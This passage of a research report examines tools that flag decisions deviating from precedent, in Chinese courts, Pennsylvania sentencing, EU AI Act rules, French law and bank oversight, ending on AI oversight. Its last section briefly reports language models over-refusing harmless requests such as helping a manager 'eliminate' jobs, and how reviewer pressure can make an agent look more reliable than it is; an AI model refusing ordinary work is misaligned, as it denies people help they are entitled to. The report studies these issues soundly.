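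The first of its two parts is a search for similar cases before the decision. Since July 2020, judges have had to search when a case goes to the court's adjudication committee, when a court leader is supervising it, when the applicable rule is missing or inconsistent, or when a search seems necessary for another reason. They start with Guiding Cases, a few hundred judgments selected and edited by the Supreme People's Court, and work down to rulings by the court directly above theirs and by their own court. They are supposed to follow a matching Guiding Case, but can choose whether to take other cases into account.

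The second part is a deviation warning, which comes once the judge has a result in mind. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025), an entry in an atlas of AI in criminal justice, describes a platform at the Jiangsu High People's Court that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the actual sentence is from the prediction. The platform issues a warning if this "deviance ratio" passes a fixed threshold. As an invented example, suppose the software predicts 20 months, the judge chooses 12 and the threshold is 30%. The judge's sentence is 40% below the prediction, so a warning appears.

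Some supporters of these tools treat an unusual sentence as a mistake almost by definition. A Chinese paper on automatically detecting sentencing deviations, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("research on AI assistance for judges' decisions"), argues that when judges deviate significantly from collective experience, their decisions should be "identified and corrected". That would be reasonable if most large deviations were errors, but measuring how far sentences differ from others can't show that they are.

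### Who gets the warning and who must answer it

The warnings that Yu and Du described in 2019 went automatically to the judge's superiors, mostly in criminal cases, to prompt them to look into the sentence. Drawing on fieldwork and documents, Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that when a draft judgment triggers an alert, the judge must also justify the deviation to the court's leadership before going ahead. Some platforms also propose a "correction".

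This puts more pressure on the decision-maker than almost any tool in the trials and natural experiments. A judge who rejects the proposed correction has to write an explanation and delay the case, and risks blame because the boss learns about the deviation even if it was right. Accepting the correction avoids both the extra work and the risk of blame. The immigration officers whose supervisors overruled their releases were in a similar position, but their tool compared decisions with a recommendation rather than with colleagues' past judgments.

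Court management also partly chooses the pattern that sentences are compared with. Luo notes that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a similar case. A lenient sentence for a defendant who repaid the victim of a theft may look unusual if they compare it only with sentences for thefts of the same value, but normal if they also match on repayment.

*Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes two platforms that show how the pressure can extend to the supervisor. Courts in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin built software that screens incoming cases and sends certain kinds to court leaders. These include cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, disputes that could cause social unrest, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of misconduct. Most of these flags therefore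 have nothing to do with unusual reasoning, and they can arrive before the judge has decided anything.

In Yibin, a court leader who receives a flag can ask the judge to report, sit in on the hearing, send the judge comparable cases or, if necessary, replace the judge. The leader may not rewrite the ruling, and has to take any disagreement to a meeting of judges or the adjudication committee. The platform records when a leader fails to respond or decides not to intervene. This protects judges from secret interference, which was one purpose of the reform. But a leader who trusts the judge and leaves the case alone does so on the record, and may be blamed if the judgment later causes trouble.

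### The right to refuse the machine

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) appear to protect judges' discretion. Article 5 bars AI from making decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The person who made the judgment remains responsible for it.

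But the same opinions also direct courts to develop warnings about deviations from judging standards. These warnings fall under Article 10, on managing the courts, while the suggestion of similar cases falls under Article 8, on helping judges decide. A judge can decline to read a suggested case, but it is less clear how a judge could decline a warning sent to someone else, and Article 10 gives no procedure for doing so. Article 5 also allows AI results to serve as a reference for supervision, so a leader can look at a warning that the judge chose to ignore.

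The pressure a warning creates depends on more than the legal weight of the past cases behind it. Guo Feng, a former judge quoted by the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, calls Guiding Cases "de facto binding", although other scholars dispute this. A warning based on thousands of ordinary judgments has a weaker legal basis, because judges are free not to follow those judgments. Yet a judge who must explain a departure from them to the court's leadership may find them harder to ignore than a Guiding Case if no software checks whether rulings follow it.

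### How much the systems are really used

Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from the courts that built them. Papagianneas relied mainly on official reports about model projects, and says they show how the judiciary wants the technology to work, not how judges behave. Even so, the Jiangxi report describes two problems. Some local courts made little use of the platform. Judges could also reply online when a higher court reversed them, but lower-court judges were reluctant to object, and higher-court judges disliked it when they did. Officials have little reason to invent such problems, so these accounts are probably more reliable than the report's claims of success.

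The judges' reluctance is useful evidence on conformity pressure. Many stayed silent even though the platform gave them a formal way to defend a decision and kept their arguments on record. Courts' performance ratings suffer when a higher court reverses their decisions. A judge may also gain little by arguing with the people who hear the next appeal, so having a formal way to give reasons doesn't make it safe to give them.

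Judges told Yu and Du in 2019 that the cases the systems suggested were often not similar enough to be useful. They most wanted AI to help them write judgments. Experienced judges saw no need for the systems, while newer ones were willing to learn from them. If that pattern holds for warnings about deviations, the judges with the most justified deviations may be the least affected, but newer judges may learn to avoid deviating before they can tell when it is right.

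Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, also warn against assuming that the technology works as advertised. They found that Chinese courts led the world in using automated pattern analysis to monitor judges, but that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. If courts are less likely to publish unusual or sensitive judgments, deviation-flagging software trained on the published ones will make such decisions look rarer than they are.

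Luo's more recent account suggests stronger effects. Judges in one Jiangsu court called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left little room for their own views. Luo also finds that judges start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it, and that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning. The summary of this fieldwork gives no count of judges or deviations and doesn't compare courts with and without alerts. It is good evidence that some judges feel this pressure, but it can't show how many justified deviations they gave up.

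### Prosecutors who see the number first

Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe a system in Shanghai called "206" that recommends sentences based on past verdicts and more than 50 facts about the case. Prosecutors use it to decide what sentence to ask for. In plea cases, which make up 87% of criminal cases in China, they may also show the predicted sentence to a defendant while negotiating. Wu and Lin found from their fieldwork that once prosecutors had seen the recommended sentence, they had great difficulty deviating from it, even when the case might have justified doing so.

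Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with support from the AI system, 206, and 65.6% of those proposed without it. The system may have improved the proposals. It also gives recommendations to judges, according to the University of Oxford, so prosecutors and judges may agree more often simply because they have seen the same number, even if that number is wrong. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in straightforward cases, where judges were likely to accept the proposal anyway.

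Wu and Lin also describe how the system spreads blame. If a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can each blame somebody else. This gives prosecutors and judges more reason to follow the recommendation. Defence lawyers can do little to correct this, because they have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

Wu and Lin propose that judges form their own opinion before they consult the AI. A deviation warning does not guarantee this, even though it comes after the judge has made a decision, because Chinese judges may see similar cases or a recommended sentence before they start writing. Their draft may then match past practice, and the system will record no deviation. A low number of warnings could therefore mean either that judges agree with past practice or that the earlier recommendations have changed their minds.

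### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020. The tool gives a defendant 0 to 18 points for factors such as age and previous convictions, but judges never see the score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form is marked "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report on the defendant. The legislature hoped these reports would help judges find people who could avoid prison.

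For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it affecting whether they ordered a report. Others called the tool "useless" or "a waste of time". One judge, unable to believe that the tool was used in their county, phoned a supervisor during the interview.

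Distrust of algorithms explains only part of this. About half the judges worried that such tools ignored a defendant's humanity, but a slim majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data. Pruss gives three organizational reasons instead.

First, the tool tried to change a habit that judges did not want to change. Some judges ordered reports for every trial and others almost never did, depending largely on how useful the reports were in their county. Nearly half the judges found the reports' contents unhelpful, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks on a computer's suggestion.

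The second reason is political. The commission received more than 100 public comments on the tool, most of them hostile, and responded by removing its most controversial parts, including the display of the risk score. The tool became less likely to do harm, but it now gave judges only two words, which many had no use for. Third, training was poor. The pandemic disrupted the commission's information campaign, and one judge had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

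Judges' accounts of what influences them can be unreliable, since people may not notice the influence. Green and Chen's participants gave risk more weight without realizing it. In Pennsylvania, though, the commission's own data support the judges' accounts, because they ordered reports at the same rate after the tool was introduced as before. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but they probably knew more about risk tools than average, so the judges who declined are unlikely to have used this one more.

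The result doesn't mean that judges are immune to conformity pressure. The tool didn't compare their sentences with anything, judges didn't have to explain ignoring it, and no superior checked whether they had. Nearly all of the same judges said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, although some resented them. Part of the reason Chinese judges conform and Pennsylvania's don't may be that only the Chinese judges' superiors see warnings, but the two groups also differ in their independence, their careers and the kind of advice they receive.

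### Resistance to being watched

Nine of the Pennsylvania judges said that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this applied to themselves. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin had earlier found stronger resistance to tools that did more than advise. Brayne studied police officers in Los Angeles, and Christin studied prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk assessment. According to Pruss, both groups feared that the technology would limit their discretion and let managers monitor them. Some stalled, and some manipulated the system's data to make it useless.

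Christin documents a gap between what an organization intends a tool to do and what its staff do with it. A court can accurately report that it has installed a risk assessment in every courtroom even if its judges hardly look at it. Brayne and Christin found the most resistance where managers also used the tools to watch their staff. This complicates the case for sending deviation flags to supervisors. Doing so should make open deviations rarer, but it also gives people a stronger reason to deviate in ways the tool can't detect.

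They also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization. Pruss found some support for this in the background reports, which probation officers had wide freedom in preparing. In one county, the officers also recommended a specific sentence. A judge who followed that advice could appear to be relying on a standardized assessment when the important judgment had come from an unmonitored officer.

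### Three agencies that made one answer easier

Public agencies have also built tools that make agreeing easier than disagreeing. The three tools below gave recommendations or categories rather than flags based on colleagues' decisions.

Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection the victim gets. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. They could raise the level if they thought it was too low, but they could not lower it, even with good reason. The rule reflects a judgment that too little protection is a worse mistake than too much.

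The 95% figure doesn't show how often officers disagreed with the software and gave in, because they may have agreed with its rating or formed no view of their own. Individual deaths don't show this either. In 2024, The New York Times reported on a woman whose husband killed her weeks after the system had rated her risk as low. Her death shows that the rating was a poor guide in her case, but not that an officer had wanted to raise it and held back.

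Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles from 2014 until 2019. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and the profile determined what help a person could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The group pointed to a lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The low rate doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most. The rate also leaves out any cases in which clerks got the profile they wanted by recording an answer differently.

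The clearest example of a rule requiring officials to give reasons only when they disagree with a tool comes from the UK Home Office. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool suggests which cases officials should act on. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicized in 2024, officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a suggestion but not for accepting one. The documents do not show how many officials accepted a suggestion to avoid the extra work.

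A small change to the threshold model shows why the asymmetry matters. If conforming takes effort worth j and deviating takes effort worth k, the person deviates only when

q > (c_D + k − j) / (c_D + c_C).

If both choices require the same explanation, k and j cancel out, and the effort no longer favours either choice. In the earlier example, where the effort of deviating raised the threshold from 50% to 60%, asking for reasons after every decision would bring it back to 50%. It would also help catch careless agreement, but it takes more time, and tired staff may write meaningless reasons either way.

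### Avoiding an open deviation

People who disagree with a tool have options besides overriding it or giving in. For example, they can enter a stock phrase when the tool requires a reason, like the clinicians who typed "na" or "ok" in response to alerts. This lets them make a justified deviation with little effort, but a reviewer cannot distinguish it from a careless one.

Decision-makers can also change what goes into the tool. Swiss loan officers inflated their ratings before a reviewer saw them, and the data manipulation that Brayne and Christin describe also happens before any deviation appears. Such changes can preserve a good decision when the formula is bad, but they leave false information in the records.

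Mandatory similar-case search allows a subtler adjustment, because a judge who has already decided on a sentence can search a very large collection of judgments for precedents that support it. Luo saw judges do this for outcomes the software recommended, and a judge who wanted to deviate could do the same. Either way, the written judgment would look as though the precedents had led to the result.

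Judges can skip the tool, as most of Pruss's judges did, only where nobody checks whether they use it. In courts that work entirely online, a judge can instead pass the decision to superiors. The Yibin platform lets judges request supervision of their own cases with one click. This may help a judge who wants support for a well-reasoned but unusual ruling. It also lets judges avoid responsibility for difficult cases, and Yibin's designers evidently expected some to do so, because they gave court leaders the power to send such cases back.

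## How laws and supervisors treat deviation detection

Lawmakers disagree about how risky it is to compare a person's decisions with past ones. The European Union may exempt tools that do this from its strictest AI rules, while France made it a crime to compare named judges' decisions in this way. Bank supervisors require something similar of lenders, who must record when staff overrule a credit model and check how those loans turned out. The earlier studies can help test the assumptions behind these rules, but the rules themselves are not evidence of how people respond to flags.

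### The EU exemption

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A tool can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, credit, policing and the courts. The provider, usually the company that developed the tool, must then design it so that the people overseeing it can guard against relying on it too much and override it.

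Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. A tool needs to meet only one of four conditions. Condition (c), as printed in the European Commission's *Article 6*, covers a tool intended to detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns". The tool must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Recital 53, in the act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher's grades depart from their usual pattern.

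The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a decision-making pattern narrowly, as a trend derived from past data about how people decide over time. A flag based on a written sentencing guideline would probably not qualify under this condition, because the guideline is not such a trend. The exemption therefore favours flags computed from past decisions, the kind researchers have studied least.

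The tool in the recital's example compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's own past grading. If a teacher who usually gives a third of essays a top grade suddenly gives almost none, the tool flags the change, which may be due to tiredness or to weaker essays. Such a flag puts no pressure on the teacher to grade as colleagues do. But condition (c) is not limited to comparisons with a person's own record, so a tool that compares an official with the rest of the office could use the same exemption.

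### What the draft guidelines require

Condition (c) allows a tool more influence than the other three conditions do. A provider could instead rely on condition (b), which covers improvements to finished human work and could include software that flags errors or contradictions. But the European Commission reads condition (b) as excluding improvements that change anyone's rights or economic position. Under condition (c), the tool's comparison may inform a human review that ends in a different decision.

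Paragraphs 97 to 102 of the draft set three limits on this:

- The human assessment must be complete, with every necessary step taken.
- The comparison must come afterwards and only establish whether the decision fits earlier ones. The tool may not infer criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
- A change to the decision needs proper human review, which must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and cover what the first person took into account.

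The tool should also give information about the discrepancy instead of only flagging it. The loan experiment with visible reasons suggests that this could help reviewers.

The ban on proposing a new assessment is hard to apply. To find similar cases, software needs criteria, either learned or supplied by people, for which facts make cases similar. The Commission seems to allow such criteria for comparing decisions, but not for suggesting a different result. This distinction is workable for the length of a sentence, because a tool can report that 12 months is unusual without naming a better figure. It almost disappears for yes-or-no decisions, because telling an official that a refusal of benefits is unusual implies that similar claims are usually granted.

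Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision, the Commission treats them as one system, even if one of them would qualify for the exemption alone. So if a court showed judges a recommended sentence before they decided and ran a deviation check afterwards, as some Chinese courts do, it probably couldn't claim that the deviation check was exempt.

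### The benefits office and the recruiters

The Commission illustrates the exemption with a tool that an agency uses for quality assurance and reporting. The tool analyses eligibility checks that public officials have already completed. It does not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate staff, for instance for their annual appraisal. After a proper review, either the original assessor or a quality controller decides whether a discrepancy matters. The Commission accepts both arrangements, though the second puts more pressure on the assessor because a colleague learns who made the unusual decision.

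The recruiter example has the opposite result. The software looks for deviations from earlier recruitment decisions before hiring is finished, and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. The Commission thinks this tool could meet condition (c), but it is not exempt because it profiles the recruiters. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Any Annex III tool that profiles people is high-risk.

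This rule removes some of the tools most likely to create blame, but it is hard to reconcile with the recital's example of a teacher, because software that tracks one teacher's grades and reports anomalies seems to evaluate that teacher's reliability. The Commission apparently wants to separate judging a decision from judging the person who made it, but a list of flagged decisions that names who made each one can be used for either.

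An employer might also buy an exempt tool and later use its flags in appraisals. Under Article 25 of the act, anyone who changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, as the European Commission points out in the general part of the draft. That should discourage employers from officially repurposing the tool, but it would do less to stop a manager from being influenced by remembering who is often flagged.

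In the recruiter example, the software runs while hiring is still under way, so a "completed" assessment apparently need not be the organization's final decision. It could be one finished step, such as a recruiter's verdict on an interview. If so, an exempt tool could flag a decision while there was still time to change it, which is the direct case that this report ranks first for relevance.

### Self-assessment and the date of application

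Providers decide for themselves whether their tool is exempt. They must document their reasoning before the tool goes on the market and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can demand the documentation, reclassify the tool and penalize a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed two items from the registration form: a short summary of why the tool is not high-risk, and the countries where it is available. Both appear in the earlier list reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. Providers must still register the condition they rely on. An outsider could therefore learn that a provider claims its tool is a deviation detector, but would have to look elsewhere for the reasons.

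A tool exempt under condition (c) is also exempt from the duties that might reveal conformity pressure. One of these duties requires certain organizations to assess a high-risk tool's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. An agency could use this assessment to ask whether flags will discourage lawful but unusual decisions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

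The Omnibus moved the date these rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date was moved partly because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. High-risk tools already in use by the new date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of such tools intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

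The guidelines are late too. The act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May, Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They were still a draft in late July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

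### When people expect the check

Condition (c) rests on the assumption that a tool run after a human assessment does not influence it. That is true if staff do not know about the check, but they usually do. Someone who expects a flag can avoid it by making the usual decision, so the tool can influence an assessment that is complete before it runs.

The threshold model shows how this could happen. Suppose an official thinks it 60% likely that granting an unusual application is right. Either kind of error would cause the official 10 units of trouble, and answering a flag would cause 3. If the tool checks every decision and is certain to flag a grant, the official must be 65% sure before granting, rather than 50%, and so refuses. The tool then raises no flag, so the reviewer has nothing to review, and the agency's records show one more decision that fits the pattern.

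People seem to change their conduct when they expect review, as the tennis umpires and the Swiss loan officers did. These studies don't establish that the EU's exempt tools will make people conform, because neither group faced a flag based on past decisions, and the loan officers moved away from what their reviewers wanted. But the studies do cast doubt on the idea that a tool can't influence a decision made before the tool is used.

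The act gives regulators little room to consider this effect of anticipation. Classification depends on what the provider intends the tool to do, and few providers would say they intend to pressure officials into agreement. The Commission also holds that a tool which meets one of the four conditions needs no separate risk assessment. A regulator worried about the effect could still cite the opening words of Article 6(3), which require that the tool not materially influence outcomes, because the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of those words.

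A later check still preserves an independent first judgment, which is the best reply to the objection. The official studies the file with no recommendation on the screen, so they can't anchor on the software's number or be tempted to rely on it instead of reading the file. They can also notice an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, before learning that most people in this position go to the cinema. If the review then changes the decision, both versions are on record for a researcher or an appeal body to compare, which isn't possible when the tool gives its advice first.

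This is a strong argument for checking afterwards rather than advising beforehand. Expecting a check can also make people more careful. Appeals and ordinary audits influence conduct in advance too, and few people would abolish appeals for that reason. But an appeal court considers whether a decision was wrong, while a deviation detector flags it only for being unusual. The prospect of an appeal therefore gives officials some reason to get the case right, whereas they can avoid being flagged by deciding as others have.

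The reply therefore works best where a flag places little burden on the official. It helps to keep flags out of staff appraisal and to have a reviewer who often upholds unusual decisions. An agency could also check a random sample. If the tool in the example examined only one decision in five, the expected burden of answering a flag would fall from 3 units to 0.6 and the threshold to 53%, so the official would grant the application. However, the agency would miss four out of five of the errors the tool could have found.

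### France's ban on profiling judges

France took a much harder line in Article 33 of its justice reform law of 23 March 2019. The law opened court decisions to the public, and legislators worried about what companies would do with them. Article 33 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

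France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban that month. It reasoned that profiles of individual judges could distort the working of justice by exposing the judges to pressure (the blame channel) or by helping litigants choose the court most likely to favour them.

The French magistrate Antoine Garapon has made a related argument about prediction in general, warning of an *effet moutonnier*, a tendency for judges to follow one another like sheep. If software predicts that courts will award €20,000 for a certain injury, lawyers will argue and settle around that figure. A judge who wants to award €35,000 will have to explain why, and may award €22,000 instead. That award then becomes part of the data for the next prediction. The herding models support this reasoning in theory, but they don't show how strong the effect is in French courts.

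The ban does little about this second problem, because it protects judges' names and a prediction of the average award doesn't need them. A company may still analyse thousands of rulings and sell the result to insurers and lawyers, as long as it doesn't single out judges. An average without names may even carry more authority, because nobody can see that it combines two groups of judges who strongly disagree.

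That is also part of the case against the ban. In 2016, the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published an analysis of appeals against deportation orders, in which some presiding judges rejected nearly all the appeals and others rejected far fewer. Such gaps can arise because judges hear different kinds of cases. But if cases are assigned more or less at random, a large gap means that someone's right to stay depends partly on which judge hears the appeal, and the public has a good claim to know this. Big law firms already learn judges' habits from experience, so secrecy mostly disadvantages people who can't afford those firms.

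The ban also hinders research on justified deviations. In their bail study, Angelova and colleagues had to follow individual judges to discover that a few of them beat the algorithm. Article 33 has no exception for researchers, so anyone who attempted such a study using named French rulings would risk prosecution. The ban may protect a good judge who often departs from the pattern, but it also prevents anyone from using that judge's named rulings to show that the departures are good.

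A narrower law could have barred courts and litigants from using such profiles against a judge, while allowing research that publishes results without names. That law would be harder to enforce, because profiles can leak once they exist.

### Why banks must record overrides

Bank supervisors have taken nearly the opposite approach to France's. Large banks often use their own models to rate how likely borrowers are to default, and those ratings help determine how much capital the banks must hold. If staff could quietly improve ratings, a bank could appear safer than it was. Deviation here is measured against a model's score rather than colleagues' decisions.

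Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, in force in 2026, requires a bank that uses internal ratings to set out when human judgment may override a model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve an override. The bank must document each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the loans with overrides performed, including the results for each person who made them.

The last of these duties is missing from most of the tools in this report. It lets a bank hold staff accountable for being right and not just for agreeing with the model. A loan officer who is good at judging unusual borrowers can benefit from such a record, although it leaves out the applicants the officer turned away.

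Article 174 of the regulation also requires banks that use statistical models to complement them with human judgment that takes account of relevant information the model left out. This gives staff a legal basis for using soft information. A Chinese judge who must justify a deviation to the court's leadership fills in a similar form, but there is no comparable follow-up to show that the deviation was sound.

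Supervisors want records of overrides partly to test the model. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote in their 2011 guidance on model risk that a model probably needs revision if staff override it often or if their overrides consistently improve its performance. Suppose a bank's model rates seasonal businesses as risky because their accounts look poor every winter, and loan officers keep raising those ratings. If the borrowers repay, the overrides have exposed a fault in the model. If the bank had discouraged overrides, it would have lost the good loans and the evidence of the fault.

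By contrast, one European supervisory measure can discourage overrides. Under guidelines that the European Banking Authority issued in 2017, banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act if staff exceed it. A sensible bank would then examine the model, but a manager close to the limit may find it easier to refuse the next few override requests, whatever their merits. With a 5% limit, a team that rates 1,000 borrowers can make 50 overrides. If the model misjudges 80 seasonal businesses, the team must either exceed the limit or leave at least 30 wrong ratings uncorrected.

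Fair lending is the other main reason for keeping records. American lenders distinguish a low-side override, which approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, from a high-side override, which refuses one who scored above it. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants narrowly miss the cutoff, and that loan officers approve 20 of the white applicants and eight of the Black ones. Each approval might have a plausible reason on file, so a possible problem appears only when the two groups are compared. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, so an examiner would want to know whether the officers had looked equally hard for reasons to help both groups.

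A bank may be able to narrow such a gap without making fewer overrides. If the 20 white applicants were good risks, the bank may have failed to make similar justified exceptions for Black applicants. By reviewing its refusals, the bank might find more borrowers who deserved credit. Limiting overrides would also narrow the gap, but by denying credit to some of the 20.

The AI Act will cover only some of these tools. Annex III includes tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so from December 2027 a provider of software that flags unusual consumer-loan decisions may need to rely on condition (c) to avoid the high-risk rules. The European Commission says that tools that assess only companies fall outside the list. A tool that flags a loan officer's decisions about business customers could therefore avoid the high-risk rules for credit without an exemption, unless the lender also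 used it to evaluate the officer.

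## Comparing AI and human decisions with precedent in AI oversight

AI agents can take so many steps that people can't approve each one, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. An organization therefore has to choose which decisions a person will check, and one way is to compare them with precedent. A deviation-flagging tool can check an AI model's decisions, check a human's decisions, or flag when a human reviewer overrules the AI. These uses put pressure on different people, so the earlier evidence applies to some uses better than others.

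### Who bears the pressure

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI model to decide claims. The model grants a type of claim that staff have usually refused, the decision is flagged, and an official has to rule on it. The pressure to conform falls on the official, because the model has no career to protect. If the official lets the grant stand and it proves to be a mistake, the file will show that they ignored a warning. The court leaders in Yibin are in a similar position, because their platform records when they choose not to intervene.

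The cancer-dose experiments suggest that this pressure may be modest, because participants judged a doctor who accepted the AI's unusual advice no more harshly than one who gave the standard dose. An official who upholds an AI's unusual decision might likewise get no more blame than one who follows precedent. But the doctor received no separate warning about the AI's advice, and ignoring such a warning might look worse.

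*LawFlow* (2025) trained a small language model on eight workflows in which people handled the legal side of setting up a business, then used it to measure how surprising each step of an AI's workflow was compared with the human steps. It flagged steps that scored more than half a standard deviation above the human average. About 68% of the AI's steps were close enough to human practice to avoid a flag. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about 69% of human steps would avoid one too, so the 68% figure alone doesn't show that the AI was more unusual than people. *LawFlow* treats a flagged step as one that may benefit from review, not as an error. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends that a language model's criticism of a rule-based decision be allowed to open a review, but that only a person be allowed to settle it.

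Nearly all the evidence from courts, hospitals and lenders applies to tools that check human decisions, whether or not a language model chooses the precedents. Aarab (2025), in *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors*, describes a related tool at the European Central Bank. Supervisors who find a fault in a bank's risk model can search about 7,000 earlier findings and see what measures their colleagues imposed. The tool is meant to help supervisors treat similar banks alike, and according to Aarab, this consistency also helps protect the central bank from legal and reputational risk. The search usually puts a relevant finding at the top of the list, but that doesn't show whether supervisors choose better measures. Because supervisors search before they draft, there is no record of any unusual measure they give up.

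A tool that flags reviewers for overruling the AI puts pressure on them to accept its decisions. The closest evidence comes from the immigration officers, who rarely overrode a recommendation to detain and whose supervisors reversed more of their overrides after the tool changed. When reviewers stop making justified overrides, faults in the model also stay hidden, as bank supervisors recognize. The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If developers measure reliability by how seldom reviewers overrule an agent, pressure on those reviewers will make it look more reliable than it is, and the agency may then remove human review.

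Training can also put a kind of conformity pressure on a model. Suppose officials approved 80% of one type of claim and refused the rest for reasons missing from the files, and a developer rewards a model whenever its decision matches the recorded one. A model that approves 80% of these claims at random will match 68% of the records, while one that approves them all will match 80%. The reward therefore favours a model that never refuses such a claim, although officials refused one in five. The model can learn an exception if the files show what set those cases apart, but it gets no reward for identifying an exception that officials missed.

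Precedent can also enter through a model's instructions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model to assess complaints against banks on their merits, but first states that banks typically find that 66% need no action and only 3% deserve compensation. Those figures come from the banks' own handling of complaints. If banks have been rejecting valid complaints, the prompt encourages the model to do the same.

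### From a library of cases to a decision

Developers often guide AI models with general principles such as fairness, which leave a lot open when people's values conflict. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed adding a library of judged examples. They illustrated the method with requests for legal advice:

1. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy.
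2. Twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of AI answer would be appropriate and which facts mattered, such as whether children play the game.
3. A language model wrote new versions of each question by varying one of those facts, for example whether advertisers also collect data.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer would be, and correct badly written cases.

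An AI system can then search the library for cases similar to a new question. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested reasoning from similar cases on two tasks: moderating comments for three Reddit communities and rating how toxic two groups of people would find posts. Software retrieved the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model marked which ones applied, and the software derived the decision from the outcomes of the marked cases. Other participants and models used written guidelines instead.

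Accuracy was higher with past cases than with guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for language models. However, Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the group had decided, so a moderator who rightly kept a comment that the community had wrongly removed would have lowered the score.

The gains also depended on people not making the final decision. Participants gave their own verdicts after reviewing the precedents, and in those four groups these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In the fifth group, participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines, while the binding method made no significant difference. Binding precedents can therefore make decisions more like past ones, but the experiment can't show whether the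 decisions are better.

Deciding which past cases are similar is also difficult. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges and draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike, and different, in endless ways. Experts choose which facts count in a case library, but a model may still generalize from the examples in ways nobody intended. Caputo proposes that the public debate these choices and that models learn from the reasons for decisions as well as the outcomes. A legislature can tell courts that they drew the wrong lesson from earlier cases, but a deviation flag based on text similarity has no such correction mechanism unless somebody adds one.

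Caputo offers a theory of how cases and principles could work together, and Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, provide some evidence for combining them. They trained two small open models to handle dangerous requests, and found that example cases with a few short rules made the models safer and more helpful than long lists of rules did. The long lists seemed to push models towards matching words, so a model might refuse to help a manager "eliminate" jobs because the word sounds violent. Examples can thus teach a model when to make an exception, if they include the right exceptions.

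### How precedents sway a model's decision

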